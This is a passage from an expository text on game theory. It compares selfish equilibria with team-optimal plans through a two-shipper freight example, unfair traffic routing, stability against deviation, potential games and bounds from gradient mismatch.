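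A simpler measure is the factor by which an agent can cut its own cost by leaving, which is 8/7 for shipper 1. Albers and Lenzner, in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Network Design*, calculate how large this factor can be when $n$ agents each need a connection to a common source and the users of each link split its price equally. If the links work in both directions, no agent can cut its cost by a factor of more than $H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ by leaving the cheapest network. $H(n)$ grows slowly, from about 2.1 for four agents to 5.2 for a hundred.

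A chain of $n$ links shows that this limit is tight. Each link has a price of 1 and one agent at its start, and the source is at the end of the chain. The first agent uses every link. It pays for the first one alone, half of the second, a third of the third and so on, which adds up to $H(n)$. It could instead buy a direct link to the source for slightly more than 1. With four agents, the first agent would cut its cost from 2.08 to about 1, and the other three would together pay about 1.08 more. The group's total would rise only by the amount by which the direct link's price exceeds 1, so the appeal factor is very large.

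The limit depends heavily on the kind of network. Albers and Lenzner show that the factor can grow in proportion to $n$ if agents need to connect different sets of points, and has no upper limit if links work in only one direction.

### How unfair optimal routing is to drivers

Traffic research gives the best evidence of how much some members sacrifice under an optimal plan. It commonly uses two measures, which correspond roughly to the two tests. *User-equilibrium unfairness* is the longest travel time under the plan divided by the equilibrium travel time for the same trip. *Loaded unfairness* is the longest travel time under the plan divided by the shortest for the same trip. A driver on a slow route can save time by switching to a fast one, so loaded unfairness above 1 means that somebody has a reason to deviate.

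Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* starts with an example of two roads. The first always takes slightly less than 2 hours, say 1.9, and the second takes a number of hours equal to the fraction of drivers on it. At equilibrium everybody takes the second road and spends an hour. The optimal plan sends 5% of drivers along the first road, which cuts everybody else's trip to 0.95 hours. The average trip time falls by only 0.25%, while the drivers on the first road travel for almost twice as long as at equilibrium.

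Roughgarden proves that, with one origin and one destination, no driver's trip under the optimal plan takes more than $\gamma$ times as long as at equilibrium. Here $\gamma$ is the largest ratio, over all roads and traffic levels, of the marginal cost of adding a driver (the driver's own delay plus the delay caused to others) to the driver's own delay. All routes in use under the optimal plan have the same marginal cost, which is at least as large as the delay on each route. If one route took more than $\gamma$ times the equilibrium time, the common marginal cost would also exceed that amount. Since the delay on each route is at least the marginal cost divided by $\gamma$, every driver would then be slower than at equilibrium, and the plan would not be optimal.

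If delay is a polynomial of degree $p$ in traffic with no negative coefficients, $\gamma$ is at most $p+1$. The standard delay formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads usually has degree 4, so the limit is 5. No limit holds for all delay functions. Su and colleagues show that the same $\gamma$ also limits loaded unfairness and their own measure, average unfairness, which is the average travel time divided by the fastest.

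The measures can differ a lot for the same plan. Suppose the fixed road takes only 0.1 hours, and the other road takes as many hours as the share of traffic on it. The optimal plan puts 5% of drivers on the congestible road, where they spend 0.05 hours, and 95% on the fixed road. At equilibrium everybody spends 0.1 hours. Nobody does worse under the plan than at equilibrium, but each of the 95% on the fixed road could halve their time by switching alone. In Roughgarden's example, only 5% of drivers could gain much by leaving the plan.

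Loaded unfairness can also equal 1, its fairest possible value, when drivers have an incentive to leave the plan, because it compares only the routes used under the plan. In the two-stage trip, a planner could have every driver take each kind of road once. Every trip then lasts 1.5 hours, so loaded unfairness is 1. But any one driver could cut its trip to an hour by taking the congestible road twice, a route nobody uses under this plan.

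Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002) computed plans for real road networks, including several parts of Berlin, in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*. In the Neukölln district, the optimal plan cut total travel time by about 9% compared with the equilibrium. Under that plan, 15.3% of drivers took over 10% longer than the fastest driver making the same trip, and 4.6% took at least 10% longer than they would have at equilibrium. So about three times as many drivers had a clear reason to deviate as had a clear reason to prefer the equilibrium.

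The percentages are somewhat rough because Jahn and colleagues' algorithm only approximates each traffic pattern. In an exact equilibrium, all drivers making the same trip would take equally long, but in the computed one, 1% of drivers were more than 6% slower than the fastest driver making the same trip. The calculations also assume that every driver follows the recommended route, although the reason for measuring unfairness is that drivers are reluctant to do so.

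Jahn and colleagues propose a compromise that minimises total travel time using only routes that would be nearly as fast as the fastest one at equilibrium. With a tolerance of 2%, total travel time in Neukölln was about 6% below the equilibrium's, so the compromise kept about two thirds of the saving. The share of drivers more than 10% slower than the fastest fell from 15.3% to 4.5%, and only 0.3% were more than 10% slower than at equilibrium.

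A carrier can do something similar with the two shippers. Under the original plan, shipper 1 saves 0.125 by leaving. If the carrier instead assigns 7/52 of a ton (about 0.13) of shipper 1's freight and 25/26 of a ton (about 0.96) of shipper 2's to the shared road, the total rises from 3 to 3.029, and shipper 1 saves only 0.031 by leaving. The carrier loses a quarter of what it would lose at the equilibrium, and shipper 1's gain from leaving falls by three quarters. Shipper 2 gains less than 0.0001 by leaving the new plan.

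### Keeping to the plan or adjusting it

If shipper 1 leaves the original plan anyway, the other shippers' best response depends on whether shipper 1 will react. Xu and colleagues concluded from their four-shipper experiment that the remaining shippers face a trade-off between keeping to the plan and playing the equilibrium, but those shippers also have other options. The table shows what happens when shipper 2 responds in the two-shipper example.

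| What shipper 2 does | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 1/4 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.250 | 3.125 |
| Minimises the team cost once, and shipper 1 does not react | 1/4 | 7/8 | 0.844 | 2.250 | 3.094 |
| Keeps minimising the team cost as shipper 1 reacts | 2/7 | 6/7 | 0.837 | 2.286 | 3.122 |
| Minimises the team cost, anticipating shipper 1's reaction | 7/26 | 12/13 | 0.855 | 2.260 | 3.1154 |
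| Minimises its own cost | 4/15 | 14/15 | 0.858 | 2.258 | 3.1156 |

If shipper 2 keeps to the plan, the total cost stays at 3.125. Shipper 2 could reduce it to 3.094 by moving an eighth of a ton to its private road, which makes room on the shared road for shipper 1's freight. But the shared road is then cheaper, so shipper 1 moves more freight onto it, and shipper 2 has to make room again. The total settles at 3.122, so shipper 2's adjustments save less than 0.003. They also cut shipper 1's cost from 0.875 to 0.837, which is less than shipper 1 would pay at the equilibrium.

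The total would be lower if shipper 2 also became selfish, as the previous section showed. A selfish shipper 2 gives up less of the shared road, which discourages shipper 1 from using it. If shipper 2 could commit in advance to the choice that minimises the team cost after shipper 1 has reacted, the total would be 3.1154, only 0.0002 below the equilibrium total. Although shipper 2 controls two thirds of the freight, it can do almost nothing for the team once shipper 1 is selfish.

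If shipper 1 always plays its best response, shipper 2 minimises its own cost $C_2$ by committing to the plan and sending 1 ton by the shared road. It then pays 2.25, compared with 2.258 at the equilibrium, but the total cost is the highest of any row in the table. A carrier shouldn't assume that a shipper that keeps to the plan after a deviation is doing so for the team.

The outcome depends heavily on which agent cooperates. If shipper 1 minimises the team cost and shipper 2 minimises its own cost, both follow the team plan and the total cost is 3.

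Apt and Schäfer describe two related measures for larger systems. Martin Hoefer and Alexander Skopalik studied the smallest number of altruists that makes the social optimum an equilibrium. In the two-shipper example this number is one, if shipper 1 is the altruist. Yogeshwer Sharma and David Williamson studied the smallest share of traffic that a central planner must control to improve on the equilibrium. The table suggests that passing such a threshold may bring only a tiny improvement.

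### Threatening to abandon the plan

If the shippers meet repeatedly, the others can punish a deviation in later rounds. James Friedman showed in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to the equilibrium. They keep to the plan until someone deviates, then all play the equilibrium forever.

Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent gives to the next round's costs relative to this round's. An agent that leaves gains $g$ once and then loses $\ell$ in every later round, where $\ell$ is its equilibrium cost minus its plan cost. The threat deters it if

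$$g \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\ell.$$

For $N$ identical shippers with 1 ton each, the required weight is

$$\delta \ge \frac{(N+3)^2}{(N+3)^2 + 8(N+1)}.$$

This is 0.51 for two shippers, 0.66 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred. Larger groups need more patient members because, as the group grows, the gain from being the first to leave the plan approaches 1/8, while each member's loss from the plan's collapse shrinks towards zero.

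The threat does not deter shipper 1 in the original example. Shipper 1's cost is 0.858 at the equilibrium and 1 under the plan, so $\ell$ is negative and it prefers the punishment to the plan. The equilibrium test matters because a threat to return to the equilibrium cannot hold an agent to the plan if the agent is better off at the equilibrium, whatever the value of $\delta$.

A harsher punishment doesn't help either. The worst shipper 2 can do to shipper 1 is to send all its freight by the shared road. Shipper 1 then keeps its whole ton on its private road and pays 1, the same as under the plan, while shipper 2's bill doubles from 2 to 4. Since shipper 1 can always guarantee itself a cost of 1, it saves at some point by leaving the plan and never loses.

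Whether threats can work depends on the loads. If shipper 1 has 1 ton and shipper 2 has $r$ tons, with $r$ between 1 and 2, shipper 1's cost under the plan is $(1+r)/3$. Shipper 1 prefers the plan to the equilibrium only when $r$ is below about 1.11, so above that a threat to return to the equilibrium fails. Its cost under the plan stays below 1 until $r$ reaches 2, so a harsher punishment could in principle deter it, but shipper 2 would have to accept a higher cost itself. If $r = 1.5$, shipper 2 could flood the shared road and raise shipper 1's cost from 0.833 under the plan to 0.969, but its own cost would almost double, from 1.25 to 2.44.

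### Groups that leave together

A plan that no single agent wants to leave can still fail if several agents leave together. In Albers and Lenzner's network game, if up to $c$ of the $n$ agents can coordinate, no group can leave the cheapest network and cut every member's cost by a factor of more than $2c(\ln(n/c) + 2)$. They also construct games in which a group can achieve a factor of roughly $c \ln(n/c)$, if $c$ is not too large a share of $n$. With a hundred agents and groups of ten, $c \ln(n/c)$ is about 23, while one agent acting alone can cut its cost by a factor of at most 5.2.

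Environmental economists face the same problem with pollution treaties, since a country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. How much it gains by leaving depends on how the remaining members respond. In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that if a group leaves, each remaining country acts for itself. In their model, suitable payments between countries can then ensure that no group gains by leaving the efficient plan. Scott Barrett instead assumed in 1994 that the remaining countries keep cooperating. He concluded that a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation achieves little more than no cooperation.

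The identical shippers show how much this assumption matters. Suppose $k$ of $N$ shippers form a group that minimises its members' combined bills, and each of the others minimises its own. Once they have all adjusted, let $w$ be 2 minus the load on the shared road. Then

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + \frac{k}{k+2} + \frac{N-k}{3}},$$

and a member of the group pays $1 - w^2(k+1)/(k+2)^2$, while an outsider pays $1 - 2w^2/9$.

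With ten shippers, each pays 0.909 when all cooperate. If one leaves and the other nine keep cooperating, it pays only 0.808, so every member has a reason to leave. If cooperation collapses after the first departure, the shipper that left pays 0.953, which is more than it paid under the plan. The formula shows that under this second assumption no group gains by leaving the ten-shipper plan, even without payments between the shippers.

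If the remaining members keep cooperating after one leaves, very few groups are stable. Two shippers will cooperate, because a departure by either returns both to the equilibrium. With three shippers, a pair is stable but the full group is not. Each member of the pair pays 0.777, compared with 0.778 at the equilibrium, and the shipper outside the pair pays 0.736. The pair still closes about half the gap between the total cost at the equilibrium and under the plan. With four or more shippers, no group is stable, because some member does better by leaving.

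For the original pair of unequal shippers, the two assumptions are equivalent, because only one shipper remains after the other leaves. Shipper 1 prefers the equilibrium to the plan, so it will leave unless shipper 2 or the carrier pays it to stay.

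## Testing whether the equilibrium is already team-optimal

Some groups need neither threats nor payments because their equilibrium is already team-optimal. An analyst can establish this by comparing the agents' costs with the team cost at every joint choice, or by computing the equilibrium and checking the marginal costs there. A match at every joint choice is the stronger condition, so an equilibrium can be optimal without it.

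### When the team cost is a potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave potential games their standard treatment in 1996. In symbols, the common function $\Phi$ in such a game is an *exact potential* if, for every joint choice $u$, every agent $i$ and every alternative $u_i'$,

$$C_i(u_i', u_{-i}) - C_i(u) = \Phi(u_i', u_{-i}) - \Phi(u).$$

Selfish agents then choose as they would if each wanted to minimise $\Phi$.

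Whether this is good for the team depends on what $\Phi$ is. The two shippers already play a potential game, with

$$\Phi = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2 + (1-x_1)^2 + (2-x_2)^2 = C - x_1x_2.$$

The derivative of the potential $\Phi$ with respect to either shipper's load equals the derivative of that shipper's own bill, and $\Phi$ is lowest at the equilibrium. The team cost contains the term $2x_1x_2$ because each shipper's freight raises the price of the other's. The potential contains only $x_1x_2$ because each shipper counts only the increase in its own bill. The missing $x_1x_2$ accounts for the whole gap between the equilibrium and the team-optimal plan.

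Self-interest does no harm if the team cost $C$ is a potential, which is the case when each agent's cost is $C$ plus a term that the agent's own choice does not affect. The marginal individual cost $\partial C_i/\partial u_i$ then equals the marginal team cost $\partial C/\partial u_i$ at every joint choice.

In the potential-game version of their freight model, Xu and colleagues achieve this by making each shipper's cost include the full cost of every edge it can use, regardless of whose goods are on it. In the two-shipper example, shipper 1 would pay $(x_1+x_2)^2 + (1-x_1)^2$ and shipper 2 would pay $(x_1+x_2)^2 + (2-x_2)^2$. Under the plan, each would pay 2, for a total of 4, although the team cost is only 3. These costs keep the shippers at the plan, whereas the original costs lead them away from it even though they add up to the team cost.

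### Why the equilibrium and the plan coincide

Suppose $C$ is a potential. If the agents are following a team plan, no agent can lower $C$ by switching alone, so no agent can lower its own cost that way either. Every team plan is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the shape of the costs.

The converse needs more assumptions. Assume that each agent's choice set is convex, meaning that the agent can also choose any point between two available choices. Assume also that $C$ is convex and differentiable, and that one agent's choice never restricts another's. Let $u^\Diamond$ be an equilibrium.

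1. Agent $i$'s choice minimises $C_i$ given what the others do. It therefore also minimises $C$ given what the others do, because the two costs change by the same amount.
2. Agent $i$ could move a short way towards any other available choice $u_i$. This cannot lower $C$, so $(u_i - u_i^\Diamond)^\top \nabla_{u_i} C(u^\Diamond) \ge 0$.
3. Adding these inequalities over all agents gives $(u - u^\Diamond)^\top G(u^\Diamond) \ge 0$ for every joint choice $u$, where $G$ again stacks the marginal team costs.
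4. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so $C(u) \ge C(u^\Diamond) + G(u^\Diamond)^\top(u - u^\Diamond) \ge C(u^\Diamond)$, and $u^\Diamond$ is a team optimum.

Xu and colleagues give this argument in the sequel to the freight paper. Abraham Neyman proved in 1997 that the equilibria of a game with a smooth convex potential are exactly the points where the potential is lowest. *On the Role of a Market Maker in Networked Cournot Competition* (2017) extends this to *weighted* potential games, in which each agent's cost changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in the potential, since the multiple doesn't change what an agent prefers.

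The result also rules out isolated bad equilibria. All equilibria have the same potential. The lowest points of a convex function form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is another equilibrium, as *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) points out for a voting-like game.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

In each of the following examples, both agents want to minimise the same cost and still get stuck.

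*Discrete choices.* The earlier example in which each agent chose 0 or 1 had an equilibrium that was not team-optimal. In a simpler example, two agents each choose A or B, and the cost is 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and 3 if they differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because an agent who switches alone raises the cost from 2 to 3.

*A cost that is not jointly convex.* Letting the same two agents choose at random makes their choice sets convex, but they can still be stuck with both choosing B. If they choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected cost is $2 + p + q - 3pq$, which is linear, and so convex, in each agent's own probability. But if both agents raise their probabilities together from zero, the cost rises from 2 to about 2.33 before it falls to 1. The proof needs $C$ to be convex in all the choices jointly.

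*A cost with a kink.* Let the common cost be

$$C = |x - y| + \tfrac{1}{2}|x + y - 2|.$$

This function is convex, with value 0 at $(1,1)$ and 1 at $(0,0)$. If agent 1 moves alone from $(0,0)$ to a small positive $x$, the first term rises by $x$ and the second falls by $x/2$, so the cost rises. The same holds for agent 2. If both agents increase their actions equally, the first term stays at zero and the cost falls steadily to 0 at $(1,1)$. Every point with $x = y$ is an equilibrium. Step 3 of the proof fails here because the cost is not differentiable at $(0,0)$. For a differentiable cost, the slope in a joint direction is the sum of the slopes in the individual directions, but at $(0,0)$ the individual slopes are $+1/2$ each and the joint slope is $-1$.

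Kinks are harmless if each one involves only one agent's choice. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies agents whose payoff combines a collective benefit with a private reward. The agents may weigh losses more heavily than gains, which puts a kink in the private reward where gains turn into losses. The paper shows that the equilibria are still exactly the points that maximize the potential (a payoff here, not a cost), as long as the collective benefit is differentiable. If it isn't, agents who take turns playing best responses may settle at an inferior equilibrium. The proposed remedy is to add a small smooth term that singles out one equilibrium and use a learning method that converges to it.

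Suppose the shared road is free but can hold only 1 ton, and the private roads are as before. The team cost is $(1-x_1)^2 + (2-x_2)^2$, and the best plan gives the full ton to shipper 2, for a cost of 2. If shipper 1 has already filled the road, the cost is 4. Shipper 2 cannot enter, and shipper 1 would only raise the cost by withdrawing. Neither can lower the cost alone, so this is an equilibrium but not the team optimum.

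Replacing the limit with a penalty of 4 for each ton over it doesn't help, because although Shipper 2 could then enter, the penalty would outweigh its saving on the private road. The shippers' choices no longer restrict each other, but the cost now has a kink that depends on both loads. A carrier that prices a road this way can create bad equilibria even among perfectly loyal shippers.

### A test at the equilibrium

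Few teams have individual costs that match the team cost everywhere. Xu and colleagues give a test that needs a match only around the equilibrium. It applies when each agent chooses a number between a lowest and a highest value. They assume that $C$ is convex and differentiable, and that each $C_i$ is differentiable and convex in agent $i$'s own choice. An equilibrium is a team optimum if and only if one of these conditions holds for each agent $i$:

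- the marginal team cost $\partial C/\partial u_i$ is zero at the equilibrium, or
- $\partial C/\partial u_i$ and $\partial C_i/\partial u_i$ have the same sign, and neither is zero, at all nearby choices strictly inside agent $i$'s range, while the others keep to the equilibrium.

If the agent's equilibrium choice is inside its range, its own cost falls on the way to that choice and rises beyond it. Its marginal individual cost therefore changes sign there, so the agent can pass the test only if the marginal team cost is zero. If the agent is at its lowest value, its own cost rises as it moves up, and a marginal team cost of the same sign means that the team cost would rise too. In both cases, an agent that passes cannot lower $C$ alone, so the equilibrium is a person-by-person optimum and, by the proof above, a team optimum.

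The two-shipper equilibrium fails this test. Both shippers are inside their ranges and have marginal individual costs of zero, but the marginal team cost is 14/15 for shipper 1 and 4/15 for shipper 2. Each figure is the other shipper's load on the shared road, which a shipper ignores when it considers only its own cost.

They pass if shipper 2 has enough freight. Let shipper 1 still have 1 ton and change shipper 2's load:

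| Shipper 2's load | Equilibrium $x_1$ | Equilibrium $x_2$ | Shipper 1's marginal individual cost | Shipper 1's marginal team cost | Shipper 2's marginal team cost | Rise in total over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tons | 0.267 | 0.933 | 0 | 0.933 | 0.267 | 0.116 |
| 3 tons | 0.133 | 1.467 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.133 | 0.162 |
| 4 tons | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 tons | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

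If shipper 2 has 5 tons, it puts 2.5 of them on the shared road. Each ton shipper 1 moved there would cost it 2.5 and save it only 2 on its private road, so it stays off the shared road, as the plan requires. Shipper 1 still ignores the harm it could do to shipper 2, but its own costs are enough to deter it.

The 4-ton case shows why the test compares signs near the equilibrium as well as at it. Shipper 1's marginal individual cost is zero at $x_1 = 0$ but positive whenever any of its freight is on the shared road.

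An equilibrium in the interior of every agent's range can also pass the test if the effects that agents ignore cancel out. In the earlier example with two public roads and two equal shippers, each shipper splits its load evenly at equilibrium. If one shipper moved some freight from road A to road B, it would lower the cost of the other's half ton on A and raise the cost of the other's half ton on B by the same amount, so the marginal team cost of the move is zero.

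Agents at the ends of their ranges may have different goals from the team and from each other. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* analyses a game in which players report positions, the outcome is a weighted average of those positions, and each player wants the outcome close to a private target. If the targets all differ, at most one player reports a position strictly inside the allowed range, and the others exaggerate to one end of it.

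Suppose two players report numbers between 0 and 1, the outcome is the average, and each player's cost is the squared distance between the outcome and its target. With targets of 0.4 and 0.6, the players report 0 and 1 in equilibrium, and the outcome of 0.5 minimises the sum of their costs. If the first target is 0.1 instead, the equilibrium stays the same, but an outcome of 0.35 would minimise the sum. Player 1 passes the test, since both it and the team would lose if it reported a higher number. Player 2 fails, because the team would gain if it reported slightly less than 1. The test therefore also identifies which player's choice is wrong for the team.

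### Indifferent agents and multiple equilibria

Comparing signs can mislead when an agent is indifferent at the equilibrium. Suppose two agents choose numbers between 0 and 1, with individual costs $C_1 = u_1u_2$ and $C_2 = (u_2 - u_1)^2$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where agent 1's choice doesn't affect its own cost. If the team cost is $u_1 + u_2^2$, this equilibrium is optimal, but agent 1 fails the test because its marginal individual cost is zero at all nearby choices.

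Xu and colleagues also state a version for games with a single equilibrium, which requires only that the product of the two marginal costs is not negative. This version errs in the other direction, since it can pass an equilibrium that isn't optimal. For example, if the team cost is $-u_1 + u_2^2$, agent 1 must choose 1 to minimize it, but the product is still zero, so the equilibrium passes.

Once the equilibrium is known, it is safer to test it using only the team cost, not the individual costs. The equilibrium is optimal exactly when each agent's marginal team cost is zero, or is positive for an agent at its lowest value, or is negative for an agent at its highest. Xu and colleagues recommend essentially this calculation, which requires finding the equilibrium but not the team-optimal plan.

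If there are several equilibria, the analyst has to check each one. Suppose two agents each want only to match the other, so both have the cost $(u_1-u_2)^2$, while the team cost is $(u_1-1)^2 + (u_2-1)^2$. Every matching pair is an equilibrium, but only $(1,1)$ minimizes the team cost.

### Choices with several parts

A shipper with many routes chooses a list of loads that must add up to its total, and the signs of the separate marginal costs then reveal very little. The two-shipper example shows this if each shipper's loads on its two roads count as separate numbers. At the equilibrium, the marginal costs are:

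| | Shared road | Private road |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper 1, individual | 1.467 | 1.467 |
| Shipper 1, team | 2.400 | 1.467 |
| Shipper 2, individual | 2.133 | 2.133 |
| Shipper 2, team | 2.400 | 2.133 |

All eight numbers are positive, so the signs agree everywhere, but the equilibrium is not optimal. A shipper can only move freight between its two roads, so it can't reduce both loads at once. Moving a little of shipper 1's freight to its private road would lower the team cost by $2.4 - 1.467 = 0.933$ per ton.

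The condition therefore has to cover every move the agent can actually make. An equilibrium of a game with convex costs is a solution of a *variational inequality*, which asks for a joint choice $u^\Diamond$ such that

$$(u - u^\Diamond)^\top F(u^\Diamond) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every joint choice } u,$$

where $F$ stacks the marginal individual costs. In words, no available move lowers the mover's own cost, to a first approximation. The team plan solves the same inequality with $G$ in place of $F$. The multi-part version of the test by Xu and colleagues requires the equilibrium to satisfy both inequalities. Every equilibrium already satisfies the one with $F$, so only the one with $G$ needs checking.

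The same condition has a geometric form, which *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) uses to define equilibrium when costs are not convex. The *normal cone* at a point of a choice set contains the directions that make no acute angle with any available move. The equilibrium is team-optimal when, for each agent, the direction in which the team cost falls fastest lies in that agent's normal cone. If the agent can move in every direction, the cone contains only zero, so the marginal team costs must all be zero. On a flat side of the set the cone is a single ray, and at a corner it is a wedge. An equilibrium at a corner can therefore be team-optimal even if the individual and team costs fall fastest in different directions.

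For a freight routing equilibrium to be team-optimal, every path that a given shipper uses must have the same marginal team cost, and none of that shipper's unused paths may have a lower one. Neither shipper in the table above meets this condition.

### Sioux Falls

Xu and colleagues tested whether the equilibrium matches the team-optimal plan on a version of the Sioux Falls road network, a standard test case in traffic research, with 24 nodes and 31 arcs (road segments). Four vehicles from one carrier each send a flow from an origin to a destination and may split it over many routes.

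On each arc, the team cost adds up three terms for each vehicle: $\alpha$ times the square of its flow, $\beta$ times its flow times an aggregate of all the vehicles' flows, and $\gamma$ times its flow. The team's weights are $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 10$. Each vehicle minimises a cost of the same form with its own weights, $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$. Xu and colleagues gave all four vehicles the same weights each time and tried four values of each weight, which makes 64 combinations. The values of $\alpha_i$ were the whole numbers from 1 to 4, those of $\gamma_i$ were the multiples of 5 from 5 to 20, and $\beta_i$ was either equal to the team's 0.3 or one and a half, two or three times as large.

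The equilibrium and the plan coincided in some combinations. When Xu and colleagues varied only the weight on own flow, the two agreed for small $\alpha_i$, and the gap in total travel time grew as $\alpha_i$ rose. A vehicle with a large $\alpha_i$ tends to avoid concentrating its flow, so it spreads onto other arcs that may already be busy. Raising the interaction weight $\beta_i$ reduced the gap.

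The marginal costs explain why a larger $\beta_i$ helps. Suppose the aggregate is the average of the four flows, as in a worked example elsewhere in the same paper. If the vehicle's flow on an arc is $v$ and the average is $\bar v$, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial v} = 2\alpha v + 2\beta \bar v + \gamma, \qquad \frac{\partial C_i}{\partial v} = \left(2\alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{4}\beta_i\right) v + \beta_i \bar v + \gamma_i.$$

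The average flow has weight $2\beta$ in the team's marginal cost but only $\beta$ in that of a vehicle with the team's own weights, so even with those weights the equilibrium generally differs from the team's optimal plan. The marginal costs match everywhere if $\beta_i = 0.6$, $\alpha_i = 1.925$ and $\gamma_i = 10$. Multiplying all three by the same number only rescales the vehicle's cost, so the equilibrium stays the same. If $\gamma_i$ stays at 10, a $\beta_i$ above 0.6 would make vehicles avoid shared arcs more than the plan requires.

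None of the 64 combinations meets these conditions exactly. The nearest are (1, 0.3, 5), (2, 0.6, 10) and (3, 0.9, 15), whose $\alpha_i$ is slightly too large. So under this assumption about the aggregate, the agreement that Xu and colleagues report either is local, for example because the vehicles leave the same arcs empty in both solutions, or holds only to within the accuracy of the calculation. Their test checks for local agreement, which may disappear if the vehicles' loads or destinations change, as it does for the two shippers when shipper 2's load falls below 4 tons.

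## Bounding the gap from marginal costs

If an equilibrium fails the test in the previous section, the marginal costs can still bound how far it is from the team plan and how much it raises the total cost. The bounds use the *gradient mismatch* $\theta = G - F$, the marginal team costs minus the marginal individual costs. For the two shippers, $\theta = (x_2, x_1)$, since each one's mismatch is the other's load on the shared road.

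The mismatch alone is not enough. If the team cost is nearly flat around its minimum, a small mismatch can carry the agents a long way from the plan. The bounds therefore also use a *strong convexity constant* $\kappa$, a lower limit on how sharply the team cost curves upward. It is a positive number such that, for any two joint choices $u$ and $v$,

$$(G(u) - G(v))^\top (u - v) \ge \kappa \|u - v\|^2,$$

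where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line length. For a quadratic cost, $\kappa$ can be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives $H$, which is the curvature in the flattest direction. The two shippers have

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 6. The total curves most sharply when both shippers add freight to the shared road. It curves least when one adds what the other removes, since the shared load then stays the same and only the private roads' costs change. So $\kappa = 2$.

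### The distance between equilibrium and plan

Let $d = u^\Diamond - u^*$ be the move from the plan to the equilibrium. As before, assume that the choice sets are convex and that no agent's choice restricts another's.

1. The plan minimises $C$, so a small step from it towards the equilibrium cannot lower $C$. This means $G(u^*)^\top d \ge 0$.
2. At the equilibrium, no agent can lower its own cost by a small step towards its part of the plan. This means $F(u^\Diamond)^\top d \le 0$.
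3. By strong convexity, $\kappa\|d\|^2 \le (G(u^\Diamond) - G(u^*))^\top d$. By step 1, dropping the term with $G(u^*)$ can only make the right-hand side larger, so $\kappa\|d\|^2 \le G(u^\Diamond)^\top d$.
4. By step 2, subtracting $F(u^\Diamond)^\top d$ also can only make it larger, so $\kappa\|d\|^2 \le \theta(u^\Diamond)^\top d \le \|\theta(u^\Diamond)\|\,\|d\|$.

Dividing by $\|d\|$ gives

$$\|u^\Diamond - u^*\| \le \frac{\|\theta(u^\Diamond)\|}{\kappa}.$$

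At the two-shipper equilibrium $\theta = (14/15, 4/15)$, which has length 0.971, so the bound is 0.485 tons. The true distance is 0.275.

This bound requires knowing the equilibrium but not the plan, and a carrier is more likely to know the plan. Exchanging the roles of $F$ and $G$ in the four steps gives a bound for that case, $\|\theta(u^*)\|/\kappa_F$, where $\kappa_F$ is the strong monotonicity constant of $F$, defined like $\kappa$ but with $F$ in place of $G$. For the shippers, $\kappa_F = 3$ and $\theta(u^*) = (1, 0)$, so this bound is 0.333, which is closer to the true gap than the first bound.

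### The published versions

Xu and colleagues prove three bounds of this type in their two papers. In the sequel, they give the bound with an extra factor, as $(\nu+1)/\kappa$ times the mismatch. Here $\nu$ is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast $G$ can change as the agents move, and it equals 6 for the shippers. The bound becomes 3.40, which is useless because no two joint choices are more than 2.24 apart.

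The factor comes from their proof. They first bound the distance from the plan to an arbitrary joint choice $u$, using the amount by which $u$ changes when the agents take one step down the team's marginal costs and then return to the nearest available choice. This bound is more general, so a carrier could apply it to observed behaviour that isn't an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, the four steps above show that the factor is unnecessary. The factor also depends on the unit of money. If the carrier counted costs in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, $\nu$ would be 0.06 and the bound with the factor would fall from 3.40 to 0.515. Xu and colleagues use the version without the factor in a later remark and in their simulations.

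Their freight paper takes a different route. Xu and colleagues imagine that the agents adjust their choices continuously, with step size $\gamma$. If they follow the team's marginal costs they end at the plan, and if they follow their own they end at the equilibrium. The second process is the first plus a disturbance of at most $\gamma\delta$, where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the mismatch in a region around the plan. The first process pulls the agents back at a rate of at least $\omega$ times their distance from the plan, so the disturbance can't hold them further away than the point where the two balance. The resulting bound is

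$$\|u^* - u^\Diamond\| \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{\omega s}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\gamma\kappa - \gamma^2\nu^2}{2 + \gamma\nu},$$

where $s$ is any number between 0 and 1.

The step size belongs to the imaginary adjustment process, so the analyst can choose it freely below a limit (1/9 for the shippers). The choice matters a lot:

| Step size $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\omega$ for the two shippers |
|---|---|
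| 0.1 | 6.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 |
| approaching 0 | 0.50 |

As $\gamma$ shrinks and $s$ approaches 1, the bound approaches $\delta/\kappa$. This has the same form as the bound from the four steps, but here $\delta$ must bound the mismatch over a whole region, not just at the equilibrium. The largest mismatch over all the shippers' possible choices is 2.24, so the bound is 1.12. This is four times the true distance, but the analyst can compute it without solving for anything.

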